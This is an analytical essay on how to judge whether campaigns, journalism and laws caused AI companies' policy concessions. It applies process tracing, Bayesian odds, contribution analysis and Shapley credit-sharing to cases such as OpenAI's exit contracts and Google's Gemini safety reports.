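# Measuring and attributing concessions won from AI companies by outside pressure

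## What counts as a concession and as its cause

Since 2023, campaigners, journalists, legislators and regulators have pressed the few companies that build the most capable AI systems to change how they test their models, what they publish and how they treat their staff. These companies include OpenAI, Google and its AI division Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and some of them have changed some policies. Working out whether the pressure caused these changes, how much it achieved and whether the changes lasted is a problem of causal inference. Researchers who study boycotts and shareholder campaigns have long faced the same problem.

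Two cases show the difficulty. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose all the equity they had earned, according to the passage the programmer Willison (2024) quoted that day. Six days later OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and it removed the language from its exit paperwork, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In the second case, campaigners protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June 2025 because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety report on it; PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) gives their case. In November Google launched Gemini 3 with a safety report and a list of outside testers.

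Both changes may have had causes other than outside pressure. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a leaked message, which Hasnain quotes from Vox, that a team had caught the problem about a month earlier. The gap of six days makes coincidence unlikely, but Vox may only have sped up a fix that was already coming. Google's gap was more than four months, which left time for many other things to influence its decision, and by November 2025 it also had a new Californian law to prepare for.

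### Terms

A concession is a change in a company's policy or conduct that moves towards what outsiders demanded, whatever caused it. Someone can agree that Google conceded something in November 2025 and still doubt that the protest contributed to it. Outside pressure means efforts by people who do not run the company, such as campaigners, journalists, users, legislators and regulators, to change what it does. Employees don't run the company either, but they can hurt it from within, so it is clearer to treat their discontent as a separate cause.

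The counterfactual, which nobody can observe, is what the company would have done without the pressure, and when. Timing matters as much as the action, because pressure often brings forward a change that was coming anyway. Suppose OpenAI would have fixed its exit papers by the end of July 2024 without Vox. The article then brought the fix forward by about two months, which matters a good deal to someone who left in June but not to someone who left in August. Promises to governments raise the same question. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recommended that companies report what they did after signing, partly so that readers could tell whether signing had changed anything.

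Attribution is the claim that a concession would not have happened, or not as soon or as fully, without a given source of pressure. Contribution is the weaker claim that the pressure was one of several causes that together produced the concession. Suppose a campaign and a legal deadline hit a company in the same month, and either would have been enough to produce the concession. Removing the campaign would change nothing, so attribution fails, but it would be odd to say that the campaign played no part. Contribution is much easier to defend than attribution, but much less useful to a donor who wants to know what would happen if the funding stopped.

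Durability is how long a concession stays in force and the company follows it in practice. A reversal is the later withdrawal or weakening of a policy. Dropping a policy that outsiders criticised, as OpenAI did, counts as a concession, even if a headline would naturally call it a reversal.

### How large a concession is

A rough scale with four steps covers most cases:

1. A statement. Someone with authority apologises, promises or agrees in principle.
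2. A changed text. The company rewrites a contract, a policy or a published framework.
3. A changed practice. Staff do something they did not do before, such as handing a model to outside testers ahead of its release.
4. A practice confirmed by outsiders. Someone who does not depend on the company's word, such as a regulator or an auditor, checks that it happens.

A company's conduct can differ greatly from its published commitments. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a safety framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI responded that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Anyone who had recorded the framework as a concession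 in August would have described xAI's written policy correctly but not its conduct.

Small concessions can also lead to larger ones. The management scholars Mary-Hunter McDonnell, Brayden King and Sarah Soule followed 300 large American corporations and studied two modest responses to activism: setting up a committee on social responsibility and publishing a report on it. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015), the companies that activists targeted most were the most likely to take these steps, which led to wider reforms over time. The committees usually stayed in place, and to produce the reports, companies had to hire people who knew the subject, sometimes former activists. A statement or a thin document may therefore deserve more credit several years later than when it first appears, and a scale that records only the first response will miss this.

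The four steps measure how real a change is, but not how much of the demand it met. Measuring that requires comparing what outsiders asked for with what they got. At the June 2025 protest, PauseAI asked Google for a definition of "deployment" that covers any model the public can use, a timeline for the safety reports on all future models, and, for each release, the names of the government agencies and independent groups that tested it and the dates of their testing. Pichai's Gemini 3 launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, gave some names. Google had provided early access to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and had obtained assessments from Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more". The post contained no testing dates, no definition of deployment and no timeline. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025),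 the passages on outside testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks refer only to "third party evaluator(s)".

The launch post met perhaps half of one of the three demands. PauseAI's British chapter now points to early access for AISI, which was not one of the demands, though it is plainly in their spirit.

### Rival explanations

A rival explanation is another cause, most obviously a law, that could account for the same change. California's governor signed a law on AI safety reporting in September 2025, so a report that Google published in November could be preparation for that law about as plausibly as a response to a protest. A clearer case is the separate compliance framework that Anthropic published just before the law took effect, which Gallagher describes as designed to satisfy the statute. But legislators are also a source of outside pressure, so a law counts as a rival explanation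 only when the question is about someone else's influence, such as that of protesters. Even then, campaigners who helped to pass the law may fairly claim some credit for its effects.

Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed the nonprofit mission on which he helped found it. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 former employees filed a brief in the case that included an attack on the honesty of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Anyone who credits campaigners with OpenAI's later decision to leave its nonprofit in control has to allow for the suit, which ran on its own timetable.

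Pressure from staff is harder to classify. Altman and other executives answered questions about the exit contracts at a company meeting the day before OpenAI announced the change, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). If employees were angry because of what they had read in Vox, their anger was part of the article's effect, and counting it as a rival cause would understate that effect. Their anger was a rival cause if they had already been complaining for months. The same ambiguity arises with investors, customers and competitors, and often only the dates can resolve it.

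Investors and customers can push a company in either direction. Kellogg Insight offers McDonald's as a case where the mechanism is "direct and easily observed". In 2011, activist shareholders proposed replacing foam cups. The resolution failed but drew enough votes to get noticed, and within two years the company was using paper cups in its American stores. This sequence doesn't establish that the resolution caused the change, because customers' tastes or the price of cups might also have led McDonald's to switch. In AI, investors are more often cited as a reason for companies to resist pressure. Gallagher cites an argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the funders of billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety promises that reduce returns.

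Competitors can also lead a company to make a commitment or to drop one. A company may publish a safety framework because its peers have, and by 2025 California's legislature was describing such publication as an industry best practice among the major developers. A company may also drop a promise because its peers never made a similar one. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

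Plans a company had already made are the hardest to check, because the evidence for them is usually inside the company. On 2 April 2025, two weeks before the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared, Google told Fortune (2025) that a report on the model was "forthcoming". PauseAI wrote that Google published the card "under pressure". Both may be true. Google made its statement to a reporter covering the missing report, so it doesn't show that the plan existed before the pressure began.

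### Who tells the story

Four groups have organised much of the campaigning:

- PauseAI is a federation of national chapters that wants a global pause in AI development.
- The Midas Project tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, and breaches of them, on its Watchtower dashboard.
- ControlAI lobbies legislators for binding limits on the most powerful AI systems.
- The AI Whistleblower Initiative supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns, and presses the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

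Groups like these depend on donations, and donors want results. *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), posted in June 2026, reviews the British chapter's first year. Under the heading "Track Record", it notes that AISI had no access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, but that Google did provide early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after PauseAI UK published an open letter from more than 60 British politicians. This gives the order of events without claiming that the letter caused the access. The post ends with an appeal for money, since the chapter needed about £100,000 a year and had no funding beyond that month. One commenter named the group's record of results as a reason to donate. Then, three days after the post, an automatic summary appeared under it, stating that Miller considered the access "at least partly connected" to the letter. Nobody had lied, but in under a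 week a statement about timing had become a claim about cause.

Campaigners sometimes have the opposite motive and play down a concession, because it is hard to rally people behind a demand that the company has already met. PauseAI called Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "barebones". That may well be fair, but a group planning a protest was unlikely to call the card adequate.

Companies have reasons to slant their accounts of a concession, since admitting that a protest worked invites more protests and admitting that a policy was deliberate invites blame. Kwon's claim that OpenAI had found the exit clause by itself helped the company avoid both, but Vox, in the passage that Hasnain quotes, countered it with a termination letter that spelled out the condition and bore Kwon's signature. Companies can also give outsiders too much credit, because thanking a regulator for its guidance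 is easy and may earn goodwill. Journalists like to see their scoops change things, which may bias their accounts too. All of these accounts can still be useful, but they deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interest or date from before the dispute.

### The promises and laws at issue

Many demands on AI companies are to keep a promise or obey a statute, so the wording of a few documents matters a great deal.

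Seven companies signed the White House voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies made eight promises, including to have people attack their models before release to find dangers, to protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety tests. The first seven companies' promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor the promises. They scored average compliance at 53%, but had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

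Sixteen companies, including Google, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) gives the date as 21 May 2024, but some press reports, including Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, put the summit in February. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework must set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and the company must not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them.

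The Seoul commitments promise less about outside testing than campaigners sometimes suggest. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. It does not oblige anyone to give AISI a model before release, set a deadline for reports on individual models, or define "deployment". PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of breaking the duty to explain by not stating whether governments had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. That accusation has a basis in the text, but a complaint about early access would not.

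California's SB 53 turned much of this into law. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. As the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out, those developers must:

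- publish a safety framework and comply with it
- publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days
- publish a report no later than the release of each new frontier model, with a summary of the risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law extends protection for whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, which, as worded, covers a public preview. This is close to the definition PauseAI had demanded from Google three months earlier.

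New York's RAISE Act copies most of these duties and uses the same thresholds. Its final version became law on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI places similar obligations on the companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but the code is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. A company that publishes a safety framework today may therefore be responding to EU and California law as well as to the latest protesters outside its offices.

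## How to test whether pressure caused one decision

Nobody can rerun May 2024 without Vox's article to see whether OpenAI would still have changed its exit contracts. A randomised trial, the usual substitute, doesn't work here either, because only about half a dozen companies build the most capable models. Suppose campaigners wrote to three of six companies, chosen at random, and only those three changed their policy. If three of the six had been going to change anyway, a random draw would still pick exactly those three one time in twenty. Companies also follow each other's news, so a letter to Google would put some pressure on Anthropic too, which would spoil the comparison.

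People who evaluate campaigns aimed at governments have similar trouble. In *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*, Punton and Welle (2015) warn that counterfactual designs may not suit advocacy, because the route to a change is unpredictable and the goal often changes along the way. In *Evaluating advocacy*, Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues (2017) reviewed 56 impact evaluations of advocacy. The theory-based ones, which spell out how a campaign should work and then check the steps, all covered campaigns to change how individuals or groups behave, and none covered a campaign to change policy.

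Process tracing is the main substitute for an experiment when studying a single decision. It tests a causal claim about one case by looking for the traces that each explanation should have left. Beach and Raimondo (2025), in *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, recommend it for influences that are hard to quantify, such as the World Bank's policy advice. The method has a serious limit. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* states that it can explain how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect. An analyst may become very confident that a letter influenced Google and still not know whether it gained two weeks or two years.

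### Turning a claim into a chain of events

"The letter worked" is too vague to test. The method in the Centre for Development Impact's *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015) begins by splitting such a claim into parts, each with someone who acts and something they do. Beach and Raimondo add a reason to each part, in the form of a "because" clause. For an open letter that asks a company to let the UK's AISI test its next model, the chain might run as follows:

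1. Politicians sign the letter, and a newspaper reports it.
2. The company's policy staff show it to an executive, because they expect questions from ministers.
3. The executive decides to agree, because refusing looks more costly than a few days of testing.
4. The release team sends AISI the model, because the executive has told them to.

Each link should leave its own evidence. The Centre for Development Impact distinguishes four kinds: people's accounts of what happened, traces whose existence proves something (such as the minutes of a meeting), statistical patterns, and the order of events. For the fourth link above, a dated email granting AISI access would be a trace, and much stronger evidence than an account such as a spokesperson's recollection a year later.

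The Centre for Development Impact treats the chain as only as strong as its weakest link, since every link has to hold, but the chain can be much weaker than that. If an analyst is 80% sure of each of four links, and the doubts are independent, the chain has a 41% chance of being right. Even if one link is false, the letter may still have worked by another route, such as through a minister who read it and telephoned the company.

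Each rival explanation also needs its own causal chain. Beach and Raimondo describe evaluators who asked whether a World Bank report had shaped reforms in an unnamed middle-income country. A domestic think tank had reached similar conclusions, so the reforms' resemblance to the report could not by itself show whose ideas the government had used. The evaluators drew up a timeline of protests, speeches and publications before theorising about influence. When several groups make the same demand of an AI company at once, as often happens, the company's adoption of it is poor evidence for any one group's influence.

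### Four tests of the evidence

Process tracers grade a piece of evidence by whether it is necessary, meaning it must exist if the pressure caused the change, and whether it is sufficient, meaning it could exist only if the pressure caused the change. Combining these two properties gives four tests. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney 2012) uses the names that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera gave them.

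| Test | Necessary? | Sufficient? | If the evidence turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | Slight support | Slight doubt |
| Hoop | Yes | No | The claim survives | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | The claim is confirmed | Usually slight doubt |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | The claim is confirmed | The claim fails |

Most evidence about AI companies is straw-in-the-wind evidence, which is suggestive but not decisive. AISI got early access to Gemini 3 Pro soon after the British politicians' open letter. That timing fits the view that the letter helped, but it also fits preparation for new laws.

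The dates of OpenAI's exit contracts provide a hoop test. If Vox caused the rewriting, OpenAI cannot have finished it before learning that Vox was working on the story. A finished new contract from early April would therefore rule Vox out as the cause. OpenAI may have learned of the story before it was published, since reporters usually ask a company for comment first. Kwon's statement that a team had noticed the problem a month before doesn't rule Vox out, because a team can notice a problem without fixing it.

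A smoking gun would be an internal memo in which an executive orders early access for AISI and gives the letter as the reason. Such memos are rare, and outsiders seldom get to read them, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that the letter had no effect.

Doubly decisive evidence needs an unusually complete record. For example, a company might make executives sign a form listing every reason for a change to a release schedule, and a court might obtain the whole file. The letter's presence or absence on the form would then settle whether it was a cause, as long as the executives filled in the form honestly. Such evidence tends to be rare, according to *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*, MandE NEWS's review of Punton and Welle's paper.

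Mahoney's main addition is that hoops and smoking guns vary in strength. Passing a hoop means little if nearly everything passes it. Large companies monitor their press coverage, so almost any letter passes the hoop "the company knew about the letter." "The people who set the release schedule discussed the letter before they decided" is much harder to pass, because most letters never get beyond the communications staff. Passing it gives some support to the claim that the letter influenced the decision, even though the discussion doesn't prove that it changed anyone's mind. Failing to find a smoking gun counts heavily against a claim if such evidence is usually easy to find, and hardly at all if it almost never turns up.

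All four tests depend on beliefs about how companies behave, which may be wrong. An analyst who thinks executives never cite a letter they don't care about will treat the memo as a smoking gun, while someone who has worked in a large company and seen reasons added to memos after the decision will call it a straw in the wind. The Centre for Development Impact accepts that the grading is partly subjective and advises evaluators to be open about the tests they used. It also repeats advice to write the tests down before collecting the evidence, though it doubts that this is always possible. Doing so at least makes it harder to label convenient evidence a smoking gun afterwards.

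### A health campaign in Ghana

A campaign in Ghana shows how the tests work on real evidence, and how smoking-gun evidence can weaken. A coalition of charities and civil society groups, including Oxfam, wanted free health care for everyone, paid for by taxes. On 9 March 2011, members of the coalition launched a report that criticised the country's National Health Insurance Scheme as inefficient and unfair. The authority that runs the scheme responded eight days later, and Oxfam (2011) rebutted its criticisms on 25 March. One disputed point was the report's estimate that the scheme covered 18% of the population. The scheme's managers questioned the report's data.

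In *Effectiveness Review*, Stedman-Bryce (2013) used process tracing to evaluate the campaign on Oxfam's behalf, after fieldwork in January 2013. Oxfam had its own version of the method. Under the draft protocol in its *Process Tracing*, evaluators finish by giving a campaign a "contribution score" for each outcome. The Centre for Development Impact later used the Ghana evaluation to illustrate three of the four tests, on two claims.

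One claim was that the campaign had made its member groups better able to plan and lobby together. Two pieces of straw-in-the-wind evidence supported it. Members had attended a presentation of a report on the insurance scheme and could question its authors, and the groups' lobbying increased markedly after the campaign published its own report. The claim also passed a hoop test, because there had been little coordinated lobbying for free health care before the campaign's report. If there had been a lot, the campaign could hardly take credit for it. The Centre for Development Impact concluded that the three pieces of evidence together gave "reasonable confidence" in the claim.

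The other claim was that the campaign had led the insurance authority to change how it counted active members. The evaluation had what looked like a smoking gun in a statement by Sylvester Anemena, the head of Ghana's delegation to a ministerial conference in Geneva. He said that the report "was actually very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures", as MyJoyOnline reported. He added that the scheme covered 34% of the population, not the 67% the government had previously believed. The Centre for Development Impact thought it highly unlikely that the delegation would say this if the report had not influenced it, especially since the authority had at first dismissed the report. It had high confidence in the claim and rejected the alternative that the authority was revising its method anyway.

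The authority, however, gave that alternative explanation. In a statement published by MyJoyOnline, it said that its management decided in 2010 to stop adding each year's new members to all earlier ones, a method that would soon have given the scheme more members than Ghana had people. It credited a new central computer system and did not mention the campaign. If the date is right, the decision came before the March 2011 report.

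Both sides had a motive for their account. Anemena was speaking to an international audience, with the campaign's coordinator in the room, and had little to lose by thanking civil society. The authority had long disputed the report and had no wish to credit it. But the two accounts may also describe different things. The authority could have chosen a new method in 2010, and the report could still have pushed the health ministry, where Anemena worked, to accept the lower figure in public. The quotation is good evidence for that smaller effect but much weaker evidence that the campaign changed the method, so "high confidence" on that point looks too generous. Minutes from 2010 would help to settle the question, because if the authority chose the new method before the campaign's pressure began, the claim that the campaign caused the change would fail the hoop test. Either way, the campaign had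 asked for free health care, and a better count of insured people met very little of that demand.

### How far evidence should move an opinion

The names of the tests hide differences of degree, and people mix them up. Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, recalls that participants in training workshops tended to confuse hoops with smoking guns, which strengthened her view that the method needed a formal basis. That basis is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about how evidence should change confidence in a claim. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 25% corresponds to odds of 1:3, one chance that the claim is true against three that it is false. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

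**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the pressure caused the change, divided by the probability of seeing it if the pressure did not. A ratio of 1 means the evidence does not help determine whether the pressure caused the change, even if it fits that explanation well.

In this invented example, campaigners publish a letter asking an AI company to give AISI early access, and the company agrees within three weeks. Based on the record of similar campaigns, an analyst starts with a 25% probability (odds of 1:3) that the letter caused the change. The analyst then considers the timing, and judges that such a quick change is 1.5 times as likely if the letter caused it than if it didn't. The odds rise to 1.5:3, or 1:2 (33%). Then an internal memo turns up that cites the letter as a reason. The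 analyst thinks such a memo is 20 times as likely if the letter was a cause, so the odds rise to 20:2, or 10:1 (91%).

Suppose instead that the analyst searches for a memo and finds none. The ratio of 20 came from estimating a 20% chance of finding such a memo if the letter caused the change and a 1% chance if it did not. The chances of finding nothing are therefore 80% and 99%. Their ratio is about 0.81, which lowers the 33% only to about 29%. A company that points to the lack of any document linking its decision to a campaign has therefore shown very little, unless someone has looked where the document would probably be. If a court had opened the company's files, raising the chance of finding a memo to 70% if the letter caused the change, finding nothing would cut the 33% to about 13%, which illustrates Mahoney's point about easy smoking guns.

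By contrast, failing a hoop test shifts the odds much more than passing one. Suppose the letter reached the decision-makers in 98% of cases where it caused the change and in 50% of cases where it did not. Learning that it reached them roughly doubles the odds that it caused the change. Learning that it never did divides those odds by 25, which would lower the analyst's estimate from 33% to 2%.

The rule also explains why self-serving statements are weak evidence. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, Befani and Mayne give the example of someone who praises a project they have a stake in. The praise is likely if the project succeeded and nearly as likely if it failed, so the ratio is close to 1. The same is true when campaigners take credit for a concession or companies deny any influence. An admission against the speaker's interest has a much higher ratio.

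Several weak pieces of evidence can together be strong if they are independent. Five pieces with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each multiply the odds by about 7.6, which raises a probability of 25% to 72%. But if five newspapers all rely on one anonymous employee, their reports count as one piece of evidence, and multiplying by 1.5 five times would overstate the probability.

### The objection that the numbers are subjective

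Critics object that nobody knows these probabilities. The 25%, the 1.5 and the 20 are one analyst's judgements, and an analyst who wants a campaign to look good can choose them accordingly. The 91% result also seems more precise than any of its inputs.

The judgements are indeed subjective, at least in the sense that they depend on what the analyst knows. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* treats probabilities as rational degrees of belief given limited information, which is a more demanding idea than "whatever the analyst feels". It still leaves room for two reasonable people to disagree. But they would disagree without the numbers too. An analyst who writes that a letter "clearly played a role" has also made a judgement about how likely such a change was beforehand and how telling the evidence is, and readers can't see either one. Stating the numbers shows them where to disagree.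 Here is the invented example again with three different starting points:

| Starting probability | After the quick change | If the memo turns up | If the search finds no memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 77% | 12% |
| 25% | 33% | 91% | 29% |
| 50% | 60% | 97% | 55% |

The memo narrows the gap between the sceptic and the optimist from 40 percentage points to 20. Without it, they remain as divided as before, and neither should be confident. An analyst should vary the likelihood ratios in the same way. Someone who believes that staff often cite a public letter to support a decision they have already made might give the memo a ratio of 5 instead of 20, which lowers the 91% estimate to 71%. The disagreement is then about how often staff do this, and former employees may be able to help resolve it.

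This reply answers the charge of hidden bias better than the charge of false precision. To address false precision, Befani lets evaluators choose verbal levels, such as "highly confident" or "barely more confident than not", each tied to a range of probabilities. Other critics have asked how to apply the method in practice and whether its benefits justify the effort. *Understanding Bayesianism* is much more favourable on both points. For most decisions by AI companies, a full calculation over every document would waste effort. It makes more sense to work through the two or three pieces of evidence on which the verdict depends, with a range for each.

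### What success rates imply about a single case

The starting probability need not be a guess if there are figures on how often companies change with and without pressure. Let p1 be the share of companies under pressure that make a certain change, and p0 the share of comparable companies that make it without pressure. The probability that the pressure was responsible for a change that did occur is then:

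**(p1 − p0) / p1**

In an invented example, 50% of companies make a change when under pressure and 20% make it without pressure. Of 100 companies under pressure, 50 make the change. About 20 would have made it anyway, so the pressure accounts for 30 of the 50, or 60%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how likely it is that a patient's illness came from a particular exposure. The 25% in the earlier example could have come from rates of 20% with pressure and 15% without.

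The formula depends on two assumptions. One is no confounding, which means that the companies under pressure would have behaved like the others if campaigners had left them alone. Campaigners may well choose targets that look ready to give way. If 40% of their targets would have changed unprompted, the right answer is 20%, a third of what the formula gave. If campaigners pick only the most stubborn companies, the formula's answer is too low.

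The other assumption is that pressure never prevents a change. Executives sometimes refuse a change to avoid rewarding a campaign. Suppose 5 of the 20 companies that would have changed anyway refuse for this reason. Then only 15 of the 50 changes would have happened without pressure, and the other 35, or 70%, are due to it. So with no confounding, the formula gives a minimum for the share of changes due to pressure. The 70% may make the campaign look more successful than it was, though, because it leaves out the five companies that refused because of the pressure.

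Analysts also have to avoid counting the same fact twice. If p1 and p0 already refer to changes within three weeks of a letter, the starting probability includes the speed of the change, and multiplying by 1.5 for speed would count it again. The 60% is an average over many companies, so a memo, or a contract finished before the dispute, should move the estimate for one company far from 60%.

### Changes that would have come later anyway

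When pressure only brings a change forward, the number of months gained is a better measure than a yes-or-no answer, which depends on the length of the window. If a campaign leads a company to act in March instead of November, a one-year window counts the company as one that would have changed anyway, while a six-month window counts the change as a success.

Nobody knows when the company would have acted without the pressure, so the estimate has to cover several possibilities. Suppose, in another invented case, that a campaign did affect the timing. An analyst gives a 50% chance that the company would otherwise have acted two months later, a 30% chance that it would have acted a year later, and a 20% chance that it would not have acted within three years, which is as far ahead as the analyst is willing to look. The expected gain is 1 + 3.6 + 7.2 = 11.8 months, and more than half of it comes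 from the last possibility, which the analyst knows least about. If there is only a 33% chance that the campaign mattered at all, the expected gain falls to about 4 months.

Laws can limit how much a campaign gains. California has required safety reports on new frontier models since January 2026. A campaign that won such reports from a company in November 2025 gained two months at most, assuming the company would have obeyed the law.

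### Several causes and the division of credit

Pressure rarely works alone. Befani and Mayne use the term "causal package" for a set of factors that together produce a result, and they describe an intervention as a contributory cause within it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie's more exact term is an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a package that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Suppose a company will give in to a campaigners' letter if it also faces either a lawsuit or a staff revolt. The lawsuit is an INUS condition because it is not enough on its own, but it is enough together with the letter, and that package fails without it. The package is unnecessary because the letter and a staff revolt would also be enough.

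Asking what would have happened without each cause gives odd answers in such cases. When both causes are needed, removing either one prevents the change, so each gets 100% of the credit and the total is 200%. When either would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each gets 0%. Process tracing can sometimes help in the second case. If the executive signed the order because of the letter before the lawsuit arrived, the letter produced the decision, even though the lawsuit would have produced it a week later.

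Contribution analysis is suited to cases like these, where the aim is to show that an intervention was one of several causes that together produced a result. Befani and Mayne set it out in six steps. The evaluator defines the causal question, writes down how the intervention should have worked and what else might have influenced the result, collects the existing evidence, and uses it to draft an account of the contribution. The evaluator then looks for new evidence where the account is weakest, and revises it. A claim of contribution is reasonable if the theory was plausible, people carried out the activities as planned, the expected steps occurred, and the evaluator has accounted for the other influences.

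For the open letter to Google, that would mean showing that the letter reached people with power over testing and that they acted on it, and working out how much of the decision the coming Californian law could explain. The last step is the hardest, and an evaluator who is lax about it can find a contribution almost anywhere. Befani complains that theory-based evaluations typically develop a theory without formally assessing how strongly the evidence supports it. Befani and Mayne propose keeping contribution analysis as the framework and using the process-tracing tests to grade the evidence within it. They tried this only on a hypothetical case, a teaching programme meant to improve girls' results at school.

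Neither method divides the credit, though donors who support different groups often want it divided. If two groups were both needed and each reports the whole concession to its own donors, anyone who adds up the reports will count it twice. A rule for sharing the credit prevents this. The best known is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It is calculated by adding the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each cause adds. Two causes get 50% each whether both were needed or either alone was enough.

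The letter, the lawsuit and the staff revolt can be added in six possible orders. In four of them, adding the letter makes the causes sufficient to produce the decision. The lawsuit and the revolt each do so in one. The letter therefore gets 67% of the credit and the other two get about 17% each. Removing one cause at a time from the full set would have given the letter 100% and the others nothing.

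The Shapley shares always add up to 100%, but they depend on how the analyst counts the causes. If a letter and a leak were both needed, each gets half. If two groups wrote the letter and neither could have done it alone, the analyst can count each group as a necessary cause. Each group and the leak then get a third, so the letter's share rises to two thirds. Counting the company's own willingness to change as another necessary cause would reduce every share. The shares are also a poor guide to whether a group was worth funding, because a group can get half the credit whether or not it changed the outcome. It gets half if its work and one other cause were both essential, and also if it duplicated the effect of a lawsuit and the company would have done the same thing without it.

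## The catalogues of promises, wins and reversals

To estimate how often pressure works, a researcher needs a list of attempts that includes the failures, and to trace a single decision, the researcher needs to know exactly when a text changed. Several groups have kept public catalogues of AI companies' promises and conduct since 2023 that might supply both, but most of the compilers set out to catch companies breaking their word rather than to explain why a company gave way.

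### Promises and breaches

The Midas Project has produced or co-produced three of the catalogues. For its Watchtower dashboard, the group compares a company's published rules with what it later releases, and sometimes asks the company to explain itself. Gallagher recounts in the group's newsletter that Google answered two rounds of questions about the safety tests on one model. Watchtower was still active in spring 2026. Its entries are allegations, and companies dispute some of them. Fortune (2026) reported that when the group claimed OpenAI had broken its own safety rules by launching a coding model, OpenAI responded that the wording of the rules was ambiguous.

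The Seoul Commitment Tracker covers the sixteen companies that promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. The Midas Project (2025) announced it on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. It splits the promise into five components and gives companies letter grades, none higher than a B-. Each grade combines whether a company published a framework with how good the framework is. Researchers studying the effect of pressure need to separate the two, because a deadline might lead a company to publish a framework without making the framework any better. Graded indexes such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) have the same problem across a much wider range of conduct.

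Official bodies have begun to use the tracker. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites it in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) when describing what the Seoul signatories did. A figure that appears in both the report and the tracker therefore counts only once as evidence.

The Midas Project made the third catalogue with the Tech Oversight Project, another campaign group that watches technology companies. The Midas Project's *The OpenAI Files* (2025) gathers complaints about OpenAI under four headings: its restructuring, its chief executive's integrity, its transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) puts the number of sources at over 200, including testimony from dozens of former employees. The sourcing is good. For example,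 the home page sets OpenAI's March 2019 promise to put its mission ahead of investors' returns beside its December 2024 restructuring plan, with a date and a link for each. But the page was published and last updated on the same day, 18 June 2025, so it doesn't cover anything that happened later.

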